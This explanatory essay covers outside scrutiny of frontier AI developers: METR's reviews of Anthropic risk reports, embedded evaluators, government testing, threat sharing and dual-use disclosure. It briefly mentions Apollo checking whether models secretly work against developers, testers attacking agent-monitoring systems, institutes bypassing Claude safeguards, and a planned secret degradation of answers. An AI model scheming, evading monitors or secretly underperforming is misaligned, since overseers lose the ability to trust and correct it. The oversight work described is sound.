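Since 2024, some AI developers have let outsiders look more closely at their safety work. Government institutes have tested their models, nonprofit researchers have reviewed their risk reports, and in autumn 2026 some of those researchers started working inside the companies. Developers also warn each other about threats and limit some dangerous capabilities to vetted users. A common grading system for audits and a national channel for reporting dual-use capabilities have been proposed in detail but not yet put into practice.

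### How a review proceeds

METR has the longest public record of this work. Since 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first review was a pilot on a single report about sabotage by AI systems. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and answered further questions. The full review by METR (2025) lists three kinds of non-public evidence, namely existing internal documents, written answers, and interviews with key employees. METR then gave its opinion on whether the argument was sound. Both organizations revised their documents several times before publishing, which probably improved the report but hid the weaknesses that Anthropic fixed only because of the review.

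Later reviews also covered what Anthropic had redacted. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope.

Two months later, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that do AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It is reassuring that METR published this criticism, because readers can't tell whether a reviewer that always agrees with a company is free to disagree.

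### Inside the private report

METR's next review of the same subject was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

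Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Researchers who score published documents can't find a gap like this, and its discovery is the best argument so far for letting reviewers read the originals.

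The review took about 27 person-weeks. If each of the White House Accord's six signatories had four such reviews a year, the reviewers would need

6 × 4 × 27.5 = 660 person-weeks,

or about 14 people working 46 weeks a year. The companies could easily afford that. Finding 14 people with the right skills and no ties to any of the six would be harder.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the reviewers' work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He argued, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap.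 That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a second reviewer. METR at least had the right to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

Redactions can be less extensive. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

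Companies also worry that reviewers will leak their secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a closed internal group. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A reviewer that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so a code that requires audits should also set security standards for auditors.

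### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September plan lets embedded evaluators follow up on whatever they find, instead of reviewing a finished document. Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic began a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six members have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

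OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms Reuters gave for Anthropic with those for OpenAI from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Size or length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
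| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Not reported | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
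| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, studied through the model's internal workings | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI also has an unusual rule about interviews. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a safety monitor for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if it could establish it independently, for example from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact unpublished when the only evidence is what someone said.

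As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a large omission for a voluntary code, because an assessor could find OpenAI's alignment tests excellent without learning whether managers skipped them before a launch. OpenAI says the projects support its commitments under the Accord. That may be true, since the Accord asks for an assessment of controls rather than a check on every promise.

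Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier lab. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material. He is right that they can't read everything, but auditors rarely do. If a company broke its rules in 20 decisions and evaluators examined a random 10% of all decisions, they would find at least one breach with probability

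1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The evaluators would have only a 10% chance of finding an isolated breach. A small team can therefore detect frequent breaches but will probably miss a single bad decision, even a serious one. The calculation also holds only if the evaluators choose the sample, so OpenAI's control over Apollo's interviews is a bigger weakness than the size of the team.

Small teams also do well on narrow questions. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

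Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three staff for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A code could reduce the damage by specifying what staff may share.

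### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes donations rather than fees, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It does accept free access and computing credits from developers, according to its *Featured Research*. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should do this work.

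Expertise can also create conflicts of interest. The profile *SecureBio* records that the organisation helped develop several of the biology tests Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. SecureBio probably understands those tests better than anyone, but it is badly placed to judge whether they were the right ones to use.

The best evidence on how to choose auditors comes from a randomised trial of factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that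 should have failed, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, and the plants faced a regulator that could punish them. Still, the Accord's signatories could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund and letting an outside board assign the auditors. The main difficulty is that only a few organisations can do the work, so a random draw would often pick one with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills.

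There is also no body that accredits AI auditors. The State of AI concedes this but argues that in other fields, buyers demanded independent checks before standards and accreditation developed. One possible standard comes from AVERI, a research institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's framework has four levels of assurance and treats deep access as essential to a credible audit. If companies had to publish the level of each audit, readers could tell a six-week project from a full examination.

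### Testing by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign with both. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots of a model during training) and the final candidates for launch. Early access is valuable because it leaves the company time to change the model, which a test in the last week before launch mostly does not.

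Government testers can also bring knowledge that companies lack, such as classified information about weapons. In 2025, British testers made weekly attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using tools the public doesn't have, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). That year, American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

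Publication is more limited. The two institutes got around the safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of their attempts, but they released their joint report in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic launched the model. Customers choosing a model before then couldn't have known about the result. Companies can also keep some results from the government. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a 2025 arrangement in which developers can have Scale AI test their models with methods it developed jointly with the US institute. The developers then choose whether to share the results, and they have an obvious reason to withhold bad ones.

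The institutes depend on the companies' goodwill, so they could lose access to the next model if they publish a harsh report. One answer is a legal right of access, which the EU's AI Act gives the Commission. But voluntary testing has found flaws, and companies may show more to a partner than to an investigator. A code could protect the institutes without a new law by requiring signatories to let them publish a summary, with dangerous details removed, on launch day.

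The tests are also sensitive, because a company that sees an institute's questions on pathogens or hacking can train its next model to do well on them, deliberately or not. MINT Research describes an arrangement in which, in the words of three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Even a secret test measures only the situations it includes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such results.

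### Warnings between competitors

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all six of its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models or safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities.

If an attacker finds wording that gets past one company's biological filter, the same wording may work on the other five companies' filters. Under the agreement, companies share warnings so that the others can block the wording before the attacker tries it on them. Sharing takes staff time and reveals a company's weaknesses to its rivals, but each member gets warnings from five others in return.

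Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to information sharing than to a joint slowdown, since US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to be a problem. A harder complaint to answer is that outsiders can't tell whether members share anything useful. The Forum could publish yearly counts of warnings, along with response times, without revealing what the warnings contained. Even a perfect exchange among members would leave out xAI and the Chinese open-weight developers, though the Forum could pass the less sensitive warnings on to them.

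### Reporting a dual-use capability

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider system that would also include governments, independent researchers and the people who would have to defend against an attack. The proposal adapts the way security researchers privately report software flaws. A "finder" reports a dangerous capability to a "coordinator", which passes important reports to "defenders".

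Suppose a developer's testers discover, 42 days before a planned launch, that a model can break into the controllers that run water pumps. As the finder, the developer reports what the model did, how reliably it did it, what tools it had and when the launch is due. The coordinator, a government office in the proposal, checks that the report is credible and important. It then alerts the defenders, here the cybersecurity agency, the officials responsible for water systems and the controllers' manufacturers.

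The defenders repeat the test and use the model to look for the same flaws before an attacker does. If the manufacturers need 60 days to fix them, the public would be exposed for 18 days after the planned launch. The developer can protect the public during that time by delaying the launch or restricting the model's hacking ability. Follow-up includes checking that water companies have installed the fixes, because pumps remain vulnerable until they are updated.

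The response to a biological risk would be slower. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of an improved open-source design tool that meaningfully helps users design pathogens. No manufacturer can fix that, so the report would mainly give governments time to develop countermeasures. But the channel would still have an advantage over the existing codes, because an academic who belongs to none of them could use it.

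The coordinated disclosure system has not been tried. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to create the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements, but Trump revoked the executive order that contained the existing requirements. Companies do have procedures for disclosing individual flaws that a model has already found. OpenAI's policy allows it to inform government agencies even without the software maker's consent, but OpenAI doesn't commit to strict publication dates. Coordinated disclosure would cover the model's ability to find many more flaws.

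The running costs would depend on how many reports arrive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead companies to report everything for fear of liability, overwhelming the coordinator with trivial cases, or to report too little if they doubt that the law protects them. The paper leaves open the underlying problem of how to measure dangerous capabilities.

Governments might also misuse the reports. An intelligence service that learned about the water-pump ability might prefer to leave the flaws unfixed and exploit them abroad. Placing the coordinator in a civilian agency would help, as would requiring it to notify the affected manufacturers at the same time as any security service. Those safeguards would be imperfect, but without a coordinator, an intelligence service can still approach the developer privately, and the manufacturers may not be told.

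### Access for vetted defenders

Graduated access, as with Mythos and Astra, gives vetted defenders a dangerous capability and the public a weaker version, so that refusals meant to stop attackers don't also block defenders.

No code sets criteria for who should qualify for access. Sensible criteria would cover an applicant's identity, the systems or research they are responsible for, their ability to keep the access secure, and their consent to monitoring. A large bank can easily meet all four, while an independent security researcher may have an excellent record but no employer to vouch for it.

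Even when vetting is careful, most of the people it rejects will probably be legitimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious. If vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the rest, it turns away 18 attackers and 499 legitimate people, so about 97% of those rejected are legitimate. If an appeals process then reinstates 80% of the legitimate people but also two of the attackers, 399 more legitimate people get access, and the number of attackers with access doubles from two to four. That could be a good trade in cybersecurity, where the company can watch what users do and cut them off. It is harder to justify in biology, where a single success could be catastrophic and a user can take the answer to a laboratory that the company can't monitor.

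Users can appeal a restriction only if they know about it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it openly sent questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. For some AI research, it planned instead to secretly make the model perform worse, but it retreated from that policy, as *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* recounts. Open rerouting is irritating, but it lets a vaccine researcher see what happened and apply for more access. If the model were secretly degraded, the researcher might trust a bad answer.

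Smaller countries have reason to object that American companies, sometimes together with the American government, decide who gets to defend themselves. They do benefit indirectly, because when a vetted company fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital in Ghana can install the same update as one in Ohio. But there may be nobody in the programme checking the software a local firm wrote for Ghana's tax office, and attackers may get to it as soon as an open-weight model catches up. Developers could reserve places for national computer emergency teams, which many countries already have, and let them test local systems for organisations that would never qualify on their own.
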